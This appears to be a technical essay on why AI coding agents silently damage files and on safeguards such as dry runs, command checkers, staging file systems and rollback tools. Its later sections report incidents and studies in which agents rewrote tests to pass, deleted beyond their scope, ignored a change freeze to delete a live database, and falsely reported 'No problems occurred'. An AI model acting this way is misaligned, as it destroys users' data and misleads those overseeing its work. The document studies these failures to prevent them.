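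A preview can also run different code from the real command. `kubectl`'s second dry-run mode, `--dry-run=client`, only prints the request it would send, according to help text quoted by Layadi in a forum question. *Using Kubernetes server side validation to validate your deployment manifests* (Prefetch Technologies, 2020) describes how a file could pass a local dry run and then fail on the server, for example because an old `kubectl` still accepted a format that a newer server had dropped.

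The server's own dry run avoids this by using nearly the same code as a real request. But organisations can connect their own programs to the server, and one of these might change something outside Kubernetes each time a request arrives. Kubernetes' design document *KEP-576* therefore requires the server to reject a dry run that involves any connected program not declared to support dry runs, so the agent gets an error instead of an unreliable preview.

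`make -n` can change files, even though it is meant to print commands without running them. According to GNU's manual, it still runs any line that begins with `+` or contains `$(MAKE)`. `$(MAKE)` starts another `make`, often for a subfolder, and running it lets the preview include the subfolder's commands. But `make` runs the whole line, so if a build file contains `rm -rf dist && $(MAKE) build`, a dry run that reaches this line deletes `dist`.

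### Previewing a folder that doesn't exist yet

Jobs with several steps are harder to preview, because the later steps often depend on the earlier ones. Suppose an agent plans to create an `archive` folder in `C:\work` and move April's spreadsheet into it. It previews both PowerShell commands first:

| Command | Preview with `-WhatIf` | Real run |
|---|---|---|
| `New-Item archive -ItemType Directory` | Would create `C:\work\archive` | Creates `C:\work\archive` |
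| `Move-Item april.csv archive` | Would move the file to `C:\work\archive` | Moves the file to `C:\work\archive\april.csv` |

The preview of the first command didn't create the folder, so the second preview describes a rename. This is a false alarm, because the real commands would work. But an agent that gets used to ignoring this message might also ignore it when the folder really is missing.

It is better to preview each step just before running it. The agent runs `New-Item` for real, then previews the move. If the previewed destination ends in `archive\april.csv`, the folder exists. If it ends in `archive`, the agent can stop before it renames the file.

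An `rsync` dry run doesn't always show where a file will end up. When `rsync` copies a folder, the resulting layout doesn't depend on whether the destination already exists, but the rsync manual describes an exception for single files. The command `rsync april.csv archive` copies the file into `archive` if that folder exists, but creates a file called `archive` if nothing by that name exists. The dry run `rsync -vn april.csv archive` lists `april.csv` in both cases, so the agent can't tell which will happen.

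Putting `echo` in front of a command previews it, as in the earlier wildcard examples, but covers only that one command. In `echo mkdir archive && mv april.csv archive`, `echo` prints "mkdir archive" and returns zero, so the shell runs `mv` and renames the spreadsheet to `archive`.

Ansible, a tool that configures servers from a list of tasks, has had the same problem with its dry run, called check mode. *Ignoring errors in check mode* (Albertdev, 2015) describes a list in which one task created a user and the next installed that user's login key. Check mode didn't create the user, so the second task failed. Albertdev could have told Ansible to ignore the error, but that would also have hidden a real failure later. *issue with ansible dry-run mode (--check) on package installation tasks* (js.a, 2018) describes a case where check mode reported a package as installed and then failed on a task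 that needed it.

Ansible's *Validating tasks* describes check mode as "just a simulation". It adds that modules without support for check mode "report nothing and do nothing". An agent could easily wrongly take this to mean that no change is needed. To reliably preview steps that depend on earlier ones, a tool has to run them for real on a separate copy of the files, as the next section describes.

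### Preview by default, or only on request

Most tools make changes unless the user asks for a preview. A commenter on Hacker News prefers every command to be a dry run unless the user adds `--commit`, which deliberately has no short form.

By default, `git clean` refuses to run unless the user adds `-f` to delete files, `-n` to preview the deletion or `-i` to choose interactively. According to Hamano (2024), in *what should "git clean -n -f [-d] [-x] &lt;pattern&gt;" do?*, a discussion started by Git's maintainer, `-n` takes precedence over `-f` if the user gives both. An agent can therefore preview `git clean -f` by adding `-n`.

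According to the Git manual, a second `-f` lets the command delete other Git repositories inside the project. Another participant asked how anyone could preview this if `-n` overrides `-f`. Hamano, who had introduced the double `-f`, called it "an utter mistake" and suggested a separate option with a descriptive name. An agent could also see from such a name what it was permitting.

If an agent forgets `--dry-run`, the tool makes the change, whereas if it forgets `--commit`, nothing changes but the agent may report that the job is done. People also mistake dry runs for real ones. In *Question/comment about -n (dry run) flag of rsync* (Korb, 2020), a daily `rsync` user complained of repeatedly discovering that files hadn't been copied, because a dry run produces almost the same output as a real one. Korb replied that with `-v` the last line ends in "(DRY RUN)". An agent that pipes a long listing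 through `head` would lose that line. PowerShell puts "What if:" at the start of every line, which is much harder to miss.

A default preview also offers no protection if the agent always adds `--commit`, because the agent then makes the change on its first call without seeing a preview. This could easily happen, since `--commit` would appear in every command that does useful work and in most examples in manuals and scripts. Another Hacker News commenter worries that agents trained to use `--force` will carry the habit over to commands where it is more dangerous. The name `--commit` reduces that risk, but the agent can still add it automatically. These are opinions rather than measurements, though many instruction files for agents already contain flags such as `--yes`.

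Terraform's saved plan is a better safeguard because the agent has to create the plan before it can apply it. But HashiCorp's *Command* notes that Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation before applying a saved plan. An agent can run `terraform plan -out=tfplan && terraform apply tfplan` in one tool call and see the list of changes only after Terraform has made them. It can also skip the saved plan and use `terraform apply -auto-approve`. A preview helps only if the agent reads it before deciding whether to continue, so `plan` and `apply` need to be in separate tool calls.

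### Checking the text of a command

Previews work only when a tool supports them. Althoubi tested a checker that doesn't need this support, because it examines the command before anything runs. He started with 1,986 valid commands from tldr, a collection of examples written by volunteers. He altered commands to produce four types of invalid command, with 1,986 of each type. The full set had 9,930 commands covering 482 programs.

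| Mistake | How the checker looks for it | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| The program doesn't exist | Searches for it with `which` | 100% |
| The syntax is wrong | Parses the line with `bash -n`, which doesn't run it | 100% |
| A long option doesn't exist | Compares it with the program's help text and manual | 91.6% |
| A short option doesn't exist | Compares it with the program's help text and manual | 91.6% |

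Overall, the checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The checks for syntax and missing programs caught half of the errors. They are exact, so they raised no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from real options that the checker had failed to find in the help text. When Althoubi had the checker ignore one ambiguous kind of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors.

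He recommends blocking a command only when an exact check fails, and warning about a doubtful option. Even the exact checks can be wrong, because `which` doesn't find aliases and `bash -n` rejects incomplete commands. But the checker is fast, taking a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command once it has read a program's help text.

The 91.6% result for options mostly measures how many programs have help text that the checker can read. Althoubi defined an invalid option as one missing from a list extracted from the program's help and manual, and the checker searches a list made from the same sources. It should therefore catch nearly every invalid option when it has a list, which it did for 91.1% of the programs.

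Also, four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, which is probably a far higher share than an agent would produce. Althoubi collected 42 commands from a Claude model, and all of them were valid. If 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, the checker would raise about 98 false alarms and 19 correct ones per thousand commands.

Althoubi writes that `tar -xf archive.tgz` gives an error because it lacks the `z` option for compressed files, but this example is wrong for the usual Linux version of `tar`. GNU's *Using Less Space through Compression* explains that `tar` recognises the compression automatically and needs the option only when reading from a pipe or certain tape drives. Release notes quoted in the forum thread *options with tar j z are optional* date automatic recognition to December 2004. The error doesn't affect his results, but it is a good reason to check commands against the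 installed program, as his checker does, instead of relying on memory.

### Valid commands that do the wrong thing

Most of the mistakes this checker finds would have produced an error message anyway. The shell reports a missing program, and most programs reject an unknown option before they do anything.

The checker is more useful when a tool call contains several commands. In `mkdri archive; mv april.csv archive`, the shell reports that `mkdri` doesn't exist, but still runs `mv`, which renames the spreadsheet to `archive`. A check beforehand would reject the whole line. Bash also runs a long script piece by piece, so the script may change several files before Bash reaches a syntax error near the end.

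But the checker passes valid commands that have unintended effects. For example, `find . -delete -name '*.tmp'` has valid syntax and options, but it deletes more than the temporary files because `find` applies the options in order and deletes each file before checking its name. The checker would also pass `rm -rf ~/` and the misspelled `rm -f credentails.json`. Althoubi acknowledges this limit and leaves such errors to tests, reviewers and other checks. A preview can catch some of them. With `-print` in place of `-delete`, the `find` command would have listed every file in the folder.

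### Edits that fail cleanly

Althoubi's experiment with code edits, mentioned in the first section, involves errors that really are silent. If someone adds a line at the top of a file before the agent's edit arrives, an instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 overwrites the wrong lines.

He applied the edits after shifting lines or changing the indentation. The edits that don't appear in either column below failed cleanly:

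| How the edit specifies the location | Correct | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted text, allowing an approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, which includes the surrounding lines | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Quoting the file's text exactly is safe but often fails, and the agent then has to reread the file and retry. The rate of silent errors from approximate matching rose to 39.3% when one edit changed several places, though this method seems much more convenient. Naming a whole function was also risky. Even in unchanged files, 12.7% of these edits replaced the wrong function because another one had the same name.

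The edit tool's rules matter as well as the format. When Althoubi let the tool change the first match instead of refusing when there were several, edits that quoted the text exactly silently changed the wrong place in 2.0% of cases. He also built a stricter tool that accepts an approximate match only if it is very close and clearly better than the next best. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials but completed only 51% of the single edits in altered files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching.

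Shell edits can have both problems. `sed -i '40,52d' app.py` deletes lines by number, so it can remove the wrong ones if the lines have shifted. Searching for the text, as in the earlier `sed` command that changes a timeout, is safer, but if nothing matches, `sed` changes nothing and reports no error. An agent can instead write the change as a diff and test it with `git apply --check`, which reports an error if the diff doesn't fit, without changing the file.

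## Transactions, snapshots and undo

A preview or a syntax check has to catch a mistake before the command runs. Another approach is to let the command run, keep its changes apart from the real files, and decide afterwards whether to accept them. Database transactions have worked in a similar way for decades.

### What a transaction would mean for files

A transaction is a group of operations that take effect together or not at all. When a bank moves money between two accounts, the database subtracts from one balance and adds to the other in one transaction. If the program crashes between the two steps, the database restores the first balance. A transaction ends with a commit, which makes the changes permanent, or an abort, which discards them.

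Databases traditionally offer four guarantees, known by their initials as ACID. Three of them carry over well to files:

| Guarantee | In a database | For a move of three spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All the changes take effect, or none | All three files move, or none |
| Consistency | The result obeys the database's declared rules | Little help, since no rule forbids replacing one spreadsheet with another |
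| Isolation | Other users don't see half-finished work | Other programs see the old folder until the commit |
| Durability | Committed changes survive a crash | The same |

Ordinary file systems offer atomicity only for single operations, such as one `rename` call. The commands `mv april.csv archive` and `mv may.csv archive` make separate calls, and standard Unix has no call that groups them. Some file systems keep a journal, but they use it to repair their own structure after a crash, not to reverse a user's commands. Windows has had file transactions since Vista, but a program must request them through special functions, and Microsoft advises developers against using them.

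Atomicity alone wouldn't have saved the three spreadsheets in the earlier example. Each `mv` succeeded and returned zero, so a transaction that wrapped all three and committed on success would have made the loss permanent. A transaction could have helped by pausing before the commit so that someone could check the result.

### Running a command on an overlay

*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, by Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, describes `try`, a research tool that adds such a pause to almost any Linux command. `try` creates an overlay, a view of the file system in which a command can read the real files but writes its changes to a temporary folder. When the command ends, `try` lists the changes and offers to apply them. The tool's source code, from the PaSh project (2023), is older than the agent systems described below.

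One of their examples is a script that a language model might write to clean up its own folder:

`rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*`

This is almost the same code as in Steam's script, and it can delete just as much. With `try sh delete.sh`, the user instead sees a list that begins with `/home (deleted)` and `/etc (deleted)`, followed by the question "Apply these changes? [y/i/N]".

The `-n` option discards the changes after listing them, which gives a dry run to commands that don't have one, such as `find -delete`. `try` can also preview steps that depend on each other:

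`try -N step1 mkdir archive`

`try -N step2 -L step1 mv april.csv archive`

`-N` saves the changes under a name, and `-L` makes them visible to a later command. So `archive` is already a folder when the second line runs, and `mv` puts the file inside it. PowerShell's `-WhatIf` got this case wrong because it previewed the move without the new folder.

Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to guard against accidents, not malicious programs built to escape it. Its `-y` option, which applies all changes without asking, carries the same risk as a `--commit` that an agent adds automatically.

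### How YoloFS works

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to an agent's whole session. Their system, YoloFS, is named after "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs without asking for approval. They designed it after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files.

YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the ordinary Linux file system. It appears to each command as the entire disk, so it also handles changes outside the project folder.

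YoloFS first stages the changes a command makes. When a command writes to an existing file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and changes the copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS only marks the path as absent. For a rename, it records that the new path leads to the old file, without copying anything. The agent sees the files as if all these changes had been made, but the real files stay as they were, and programs outside the session, such as the user's file manager, still read the old versions.

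YoloFS also adds a line to a journal for each file it stages, deletes or renames. The line records what the path pointed to before the change. After each command, YoloFS adds a marker to the journal, and this marker is the snapshot. If a later command changes a file that is already in the store, YoloFS makes another copy and keeps the older one.

YoloFS uses the journal lines since the last marker to show the agent which files the command created, modified, deleted or renamed. The agent can then continue or "travel" back to an earlier snapshot. Travelling back doesn't erase the abandoned steps, so the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake.

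At the end, the user runs `yolo review` to see the combined changes, then `yolo commit` or `yolo abort`. Only the user can do this. YoloFS's kernel component checks where each request comes from and rejects a commit from the agent's side.

Existing tools do parts of this job. Git doesn't track ignored files or anything outside the repository, and an agent can delete its history. The file system ZFS takes snapshots with little overhead, but the user would have to move existing data onto it, and rolling back a whole disk may discard the user's recent work. OverlayFS, the Linux component behind `try`, copies a file's full contents when a command renames it and needs another layer for each snapshot. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, it failed at about 50 snapshots.

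### The three spreadsheets again

Zhong and colleagues didn't test the three-file move, but their rules are precise enough to work out what would happen. The folder contains `april.csv`, `may.csv` and `june.csv`, and the agent wrongly believes that `archive` is a folder.

| Command | What `archive` leads to afterwards | What the list of changes should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| `mv april.csv archive` | The real `april.csv` | `april.csv` is now called `archive` |
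| `mv may.csv archive` | The real `may.csv` | `may.csv` is gone and `archive` has changed |
| `mv june.csv archive` | The real `june.csv` | `june.csv` is gone and `archive` has changed |

The first list already shows the mistake, because the agent expected `archive/april.csv`. If the agent notices only after the second command, it can return to the first snapshot, where `archive` contains April's figures and `may.csv` is still in place. It can then rename `archive` back to `april.csv` and create the folder.

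If the agent doesn't notice the mistake, the user's review should show that `april.csv` and `may.csv` are deleted and `june.csv` is now `archive`. A request to move three files shouldn't delete any of them. All three originals are still on the real disk, and `yolo abort` leaves them there. But if the user types `yolo commit` without reading the list of changes, YoloFS deletes April's and May's figures from the real disk.

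### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test whether agents use this information, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deletes documentation, and in another, packaging a program deletes its source code. Some commands were short, readable scripts, while others were compiled programs that the agent couldn't easily inspect.

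Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted the tasks with and without YoloFS. Without it, the agent let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight, without being told to look for destructive changes. In one task, a program that was supposed to check code style deleted two files. The agent saw that they had disappeared, reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool, and restored them.

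It accepted the damage in the other three tasks because the changes seemed to fit the job:

| Task | Hidden damage | Why the agent accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy a program | Copies the source folder elsewhere, then deletes the original | It took the deletion for a normal part of deployment |
| Install dependencies | Replaces two settings files with default values | It judged the new contents safe and expected |
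| Fix configuration files | Resets the settings | It took the resets for the requested fixes |

So the agent saw these changes but misjudged them. YoloFS still kept them off the real disk, which is why Zhong and colleagues count all 11 tasks as free of permanent harm. That count assumes a user reviews the changes and rejects the bad ones, but the experiment had no human reviewers. The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short. In a separate speed test, YoloFS committed more than 100,000 files after work on the Linux kernel, and nobody would read a list that long line by line.

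The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, and Claude Code alone 0.9 times. The YoloFS figure excludes the final review because the agent doesn't have to wait for it. OpenAI's Codex did as well without YoloFS, with 100% success and an average of 0.4 interruptions.

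These results suggest that staging doesn't interfere with simple work. YoloFS runs only on Linux, though, so it couldn't have prevented the Windows losses described earlier.

### When the exit status decides

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) proposes a simpler design that treats each tool call as a transaction. The sandbox runs read-only commands such as `ls` directly and blocks commands on a list of destructive ones. Before any other command, it copies the project folder. It restores the copy if the command returns a non-zero status and discards it if the command returns zero.

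This works for an installation that fails halfway and returns an error. But it relies on the exit status, which can be wrong in both directions. Suppose an agent runs this command to archive some spreadsheets and then delete the originals:

`tar -cf reports.tar *.csv && rm *.csv`

If `tar` is an alias for `tar -w` and the input is closed, `tar` skips every file and returns zero, as in the earlier backup example. The shell therefore runs `rm`, which deletes the spreadsheets and also returns zero. The sandbox treats the whole line as a success and throws away the last copy of the files. The three-file move would have the same result.

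The design can also undo useful work. `pytest > test.log` returns 1 when a test fails, so the sandbox would restore the old folder and remove the log that the agent needs to find the bug.

Yan reports a 100% success rate in rolling back failures, in 20 attempts. The sandbox restores files only after a non-zero exit status, so those failures can't have included a command that failed but returned zero. Yan gives the overhead of copying as 14.5%, but the paper's times are 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 with it, an overhead of about 39%.

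A safer version would keep the copy for a while after a command exits with status zero. YoloFS in effect does this, because it takes a snapshot after every command, whatever the exit status, and keeps it until the user decides.

### Returning to an earlier step

Restoring the files does not fully undo a mistake, because the model's context still contains the abandoned steps. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the context and the project folder together each time the harness calls the model. When an agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier point and write a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the folder and context from that point and adds the note to the context.

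GPT-5.4 succeeded on 62.2% of 82 long engineering tasks when it could only continue from its current state, and on 87.8% with AgentRewind. Restoring the context but not the files reduced success to 43.9%, lower than with no rewind. This is probably because the agent's context then described the old files while its later changes were still on disk.

In one task, a program overwrote six deliberately broken test files with valid ones. An agent without rewind tried to recreate the broken files, but its versions didn't match the originals. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the point just before the mistake, which restored the originals, and reran the program with the right setting.

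A checking program helped the agents notice their mistakes by reporting, after each attempt, the first requirement that the work didn't meet. In ordinary work, an agent gets no such message after a silent failure, so it may never decide to go back.

Zhuang and colleagues are unusually specific about what AgentRewind can't restore:

| Item | After a rewind |
|---|---|
| Network requests and calls to outside services | Their effects remain |
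| Programs running outside the project folder | Their state remains |
| A `.git` folder at the top of the project | Stays as it is, so the agent's commits remain while the files go back |
| Secrets and settings in files such as `.env` | Stay as they are |
| Caches and build folders | AgentRewind deletes them |
| Empty folders | Not restored |
| File permissions, except whether a file is executable | Not restored |

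Failing to restore empty folders could bring back the spreadsheet problem. Suppose an agent creates an empty `archive` folder, later deletes it, and then rewinds to the moment after it created the folder. The agent's restored context indicates that `archive` exists, but the folder is missing from the disk. If the agent runs `mv april.csv archive`, the command renames the file to `archive` instead of moving it into a folder.

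OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, gives the undo command to the user instead. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes two mechanisms. The first is a log of the last 50 changes the agent made with its own file tools. This log misses changes made by shell commands such as `npm install`, so OpenDev also keeps a "shadow" Git repository, separate from the user's, where it records the project's state at every step that changes files. The `/undo` command compares the current files with a recorded state and restores those that differ.

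A shadow repository would have helped after the deletion through junctions, because that deletion also destroyed much of the project's own Git data. But it skips files that Git is set to ignore in the project, which often include `.env`. OpenDev also stores it in the user's home folder, so an accidental `rm -rf ~/` would delete the snapshots too.

Frequent snapshots don't have to be slow. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, built a system that saves running programs as well as files. It stores only the parts of the disk and memory that changed since the last snapshot, and it does much of this while the harness waits for the model's reply. The researchers replayed recorded agent sessions with a snapshot after each tool call:

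| Tasks | Added time with Planarian | Added time with full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Nine system-administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |

A faster model would leave less waiting time to hide the work in, so the percentages could rise. Planarian also needs the agent to work inside a container on ZFS, which most people's computers don't use.

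### What a snapshot can't take back

All these systems can restore a file because they control the disk it is on, but they don't control a payment service or someone else's inbox. Yan points out that restoring a local snapshot can't make an HTTP request "un-sent".

Restoring only the local files can make things worse. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If a rollback removes the report but not the database changes, the user loses the best record of what the agent changed.

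Once a program has read a private key and sent it to a stranger, restoring the key file doesn't undo the leak, and the owner has to replace the key. YoloFS therefore lets commands change files freely within the staged copy, but by default it prompts the user before a command reads files in the home folder. The prompt names the path, so it is more informative than a request to approve `cargo build`.

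For other outside effects, developers often use a compensating action, a second operation that offsets the first. A refund compensates for a charge, and deleting a rented server compensates for creating it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces this approach to "sagas", which split a long transaction into smaller ones and give each a compensating action.

Planarian does this for a database. Suppose an agent asks to change the price of 40 products. Planarian saves the 40 original rows, makes the change, then records which rows it affected, all within one database transaction. To roll back several requests, it applies the saved values in reverse order. It refuses to run any request it can't undo. In a test with 50 database tasks, the method added about 3% to the total time. It assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a colleague had corrected one of the prices in the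 meantime, restoring the old row could erase the correction.

A compensating action can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that such an action is a separate operation with its own permissions, and it may not reverse every consequence. The agent also may not know whether there is anything to compensate for, because an HTTP error doesn't prove that the request had no effect. If a payment request ends in an error, the payment may still have gone through, and an agent that tries again could charge the customer twice.

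Letting the model choose the compensating action is also risky, because a model that has just made one mistake could easily make another during the repair. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find the right operation and its inputs.

Where no good compensation exists, it is safer to delay the action. *Atomix* (2026) tested this with a workflow that sent real emails and could be cancelled for five reasons, such as a tool failure or a timeout. With compensation, cancelled runs still sent emails for four of the five reasons. When Atomix held each email until the run was ready to commit, cancelled runs sent no emails, and all the valid emails still arrived.

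Delay has limits too. An agent can't read the reply to an unsent email or test a server it hasn't created, so it has to commit some steps before it can continue. Sending a held message isn't fully reliable either. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) discusses the "outbox" pattern, in which a program saves a message together with its other changes and sends it afterwards. This keeps the message from getting lost between the two steps, but doesn't guarantee that it takes effect exactly once.

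### Who decides when to commit

The systems give this decision to different parties:

| System | Who or what makes the changes permanent |
|---|---|
| `try` | Whoever runs it, which could be the agent |
| Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing | An exit status of zero |
| YoloFS | The user |
| Cordon | A set of checks on the whole task |

The exit status is the least reliable basis for deciding whether to commit changes, for the reasons above. The agent's judgment is better. In the YoloFS test, it rejected eight of the 11 harmful results but would have committed the other three. Those three decisions depended on what the user wanted, and only the user could know, for example, whether the old settings mattered.

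Reviewing changes at the end of a session only helps if the user reads them carefully. Someone who approves every command without reading it may well approve a list of changes the same way. One list is less tiring than dozens of prompts, but it can be long, and by then the user may just want the result.

Waiting for the user can also lead to lost edits. Suppose the agent stages a new version of `budget.csv`, and the user edits the real file before committing. The commit that Zhong and colleagues describe puts the agent's version at that path, so it could overwrite the user's edit. *When AI Agents Commit* is stricter and requires that whatever a check confirmed still be true when the system acts on it. For files, a commit could stop if the real file had changed since the agent first opened it.

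Automatic checks can take over part of the review. *Cordon* (2026) proposes a transaction that covers a whole task and holds outside effects until the task passes a set of checks, including one that the agent had the authority to act. Once Cordon releases an effect, it no longer treats that effect as simply reversible.

Such checks can be simple. For a request to move files, a program could count the files before and after and refuse to commit if any had disappeared. In the spreadsheet example, it would find one file where there had been three. But it would have to know that the task was a move, because in a clean-up the user might want the same drop in the number of files.

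## Whether the tools, the harness or the model should change

A program that counts files before a commit can save April's and May's figures without any change to `mv` or to the model. Developers could also add an option to the command, or teach the model to check the destination before it moves anything. Each of these repairs takes time, and Unix commands would be the hardest to change because so much other software depends on them.

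The case for redesigning them anyway rests on four claims:

- The conventions cause much of the harm that agents do.
- Better models won't simply learn to avoid the traps.
- Agents do better with changed interfaces.
- The improvement is worth more than it costs.

### How much of the harm comes from the commands

The most detailed evidence on causes comes from 290 public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied before they designed YoloFS. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most (205) are GitHub issues. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. They cover 13 harnesses, led by Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). In 158 reports, an agent caused confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm.

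The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to work out their definitions. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and they checked its labels against their own and reviewed the rest. They found 130 reports in which the model took a wrong action, and some of these fit more than one category:

| The model's mistake | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | Changes a test so that it passes, instead of fixing the program |
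| Wrong scope | 50 | Deletes all the project's code when asked to delete only its own files |
| Incorrect tool use | 27 | Wipes a drive because of bad quotation marks |

The path errors described earlier, such as the unquoted `~`, belong in the last row, which covers only 9% of the reports. By this count, the conventions are a minor cause. An agent that rewrites a test to make it pass would do so no matter how clear its tools' output was.

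The figure of 27 may be too low, though, because the study attributes each failure to the model, the harness or the user and has no category for a misleading command. Some of the "wrong goal" reports describe agents deleting files they had been asked to archive or rename. A user would also find a file missing if `mv` had replaced one spreadsheet with another, although these agents may in fact have deleted the files.

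The conventions can also affect what happens after a mistake. In 68% of the reports that show the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Silent commands make this kind of error easier, but they can't explain all of the 68%, because some of those agents were following an attacker's instructions and others may have deleted what they meant to delete.

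*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) also found that commands were not the main problem. The study searched 16,586 GitHub issues and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary work. In 40% of them, the agent violated a user's instruction or constraint. The most common contributing factor, in 244 cases, was that the agent gave these too little weight. Another 134 cases involved a badly configured tool or programming interface, often because the agent relied on its training instead of checking the environment. Only some of these concern shell commands. In one, the agent added a software library without checking that it would run on the user's cloud service. Both studies draw on Claude Code's issue tracker, so they probably share some reports.

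Neither study can show how often agents fail. To calculate a rate, you would also need to know how many tasks went well, and people don't file bug reports about those. Al Hasan and Biswas found that bug fixing and setup accounted for over 65% of the failures, but people may use agents more for those jobs. Many reports also leave out the model's version, so they can't show whether newer models do better.

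Silent failures are especially likely to be missing from the data. In the file study, 83% of the users whose awareness is known noticed the harm immediately. But someone whose `sed` command changed nothing may never notice, or may blame something else.

Some harm has little to do with how a command reports its results. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by chatting with an AI. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. A clearer confirmation from the database would have come only after the deletion, too late to prevent it. The agent later said it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, so a better explanation of the empty results might have helped. But that is the agent's own account,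 and the freeze should have stopped it whatever the queries returned.

Replit's remedies were a separate database for development, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. A separate database would have protected the data even if the agent had made the same decision. The agent told Lemkin that rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself.

### Will better models learn the traps?

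Models already know the manuals well, and they could learn many of these traps completely. For example, PowerShell doesn't treat a backslash as an escape character on any computer, so a model that has learned this can apply it wherever it uses PowerShell. As models improve, fewer drives will probably be lost to quoting errors.

These errors haven't disappeared. Cursor users reported more of them in June and July 2026, and reports of the deleted profile folder and the junction incident followed in August and September. The error rate could still be falling, because people run far more agents than they did a year earlier. But the reports show that knowing the manuals hasn't been enough to prevent the errors so far.

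Other traps depend on facts about one particular computer, which no manual contains:

| What the agent needs to know | Can it learn this in training? | How it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| How PowerShell treats `\"` | Yes | From the documentation |
| What exit status 1 from `grep` means | Yes | From the manual |
| Which options the installed version accepts | Partly | `--help` |
| Whether `archive` is a folder | No | `test -d archive` |
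| Whether `rm` is an alias | No | `type rm` |
| Whether the backup disk is connected | No | `mountpoint /mnt/backup` |

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a better model can't close this gap by itself. They borrow a limit from the theory of communication:

*I*₍corrective₎ ≤ *C*₍channel₎

The left side is the rate of information a controller needs to correct errors, and the right side is the most that its source of feedback can carry. If the feedback can't carry enough, improving the controller doesn't help. After `rm -f old.log`, for example, the agent needs a single yes-or-no answer about whether the file existed, but the reply doesn't contain it, so even the most capable model would have to guess.

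But this limit applies to one reply, and an agent can run another command to check the result. Models can learn to do that, and one model in the calendar experiment by Xu and colleagues already did so after every write. Training can probably remove the traps that depend on fixed rules, and it can teach models to check for the rest. Each check still takes an extra command, and it has to come before the damage, because reading back the result would not have saved the files from a script that deleted 500 of them a second.

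### Do changed interfaces help?

Earlier sections described several experiments with changed interfaces. Some compared the same models on the same tasks, which makes them much easier to interpret:

| Change | Result | Was the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent's interface instead of a plain shell | 18% of problems solved, up from 11% | Same model and problems, but many changes at once |
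| RECEIPT's report on a waiting program | 9 false successes, down from 34 | Same models and tasks |
| A service that returns what it stored | 79% success, up from 46% | Same models and tasks |
| YoloFS's list of changed files | Damage undone in 8 of 11 tasks, up from none | Same version of Claude Code |
| CLI Agent Spec's rules | 14 of 15 attempts correct, up from 8 | Same model, but only five tasks, chosen by the project |
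| Althoubi's checker | 95.8% of invalid commands caught | No agent used it |

In all three of the cleanest comparisons, the agent got new information about what had happened, so these comparisons don't show that changing the syntax alone would help.

Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, tested syntax separately by giving six models the same actions in two forms. One form used typed tools in the style of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), with a name and labelled fields for each action. The other used text commands with arguments. The same program checked and carried out the actions in both cases, so only what the model read and wrote differed.

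The form made a large difference, but neither form was always better. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-14B:

| Environment | Text commands | Typed tools | Change in tokens per task with typed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 56.7 | 20.1 | 54,900 more |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 59.5 | 64.4 | 35,000 fewer |

The text commands in this test were not a real shell, and several of the models were small, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current agent would handle `mv`. But the experiment is good evidence that a typed format won't necessarily help by itself. A simpler change worked more consistently. When a model had chosen a valid action but written it incorrectly, Shi and colleagues kept the action and asked the model to correct only the wording. They tested this on one model, and its score rose in all six settings, by up to nine points.

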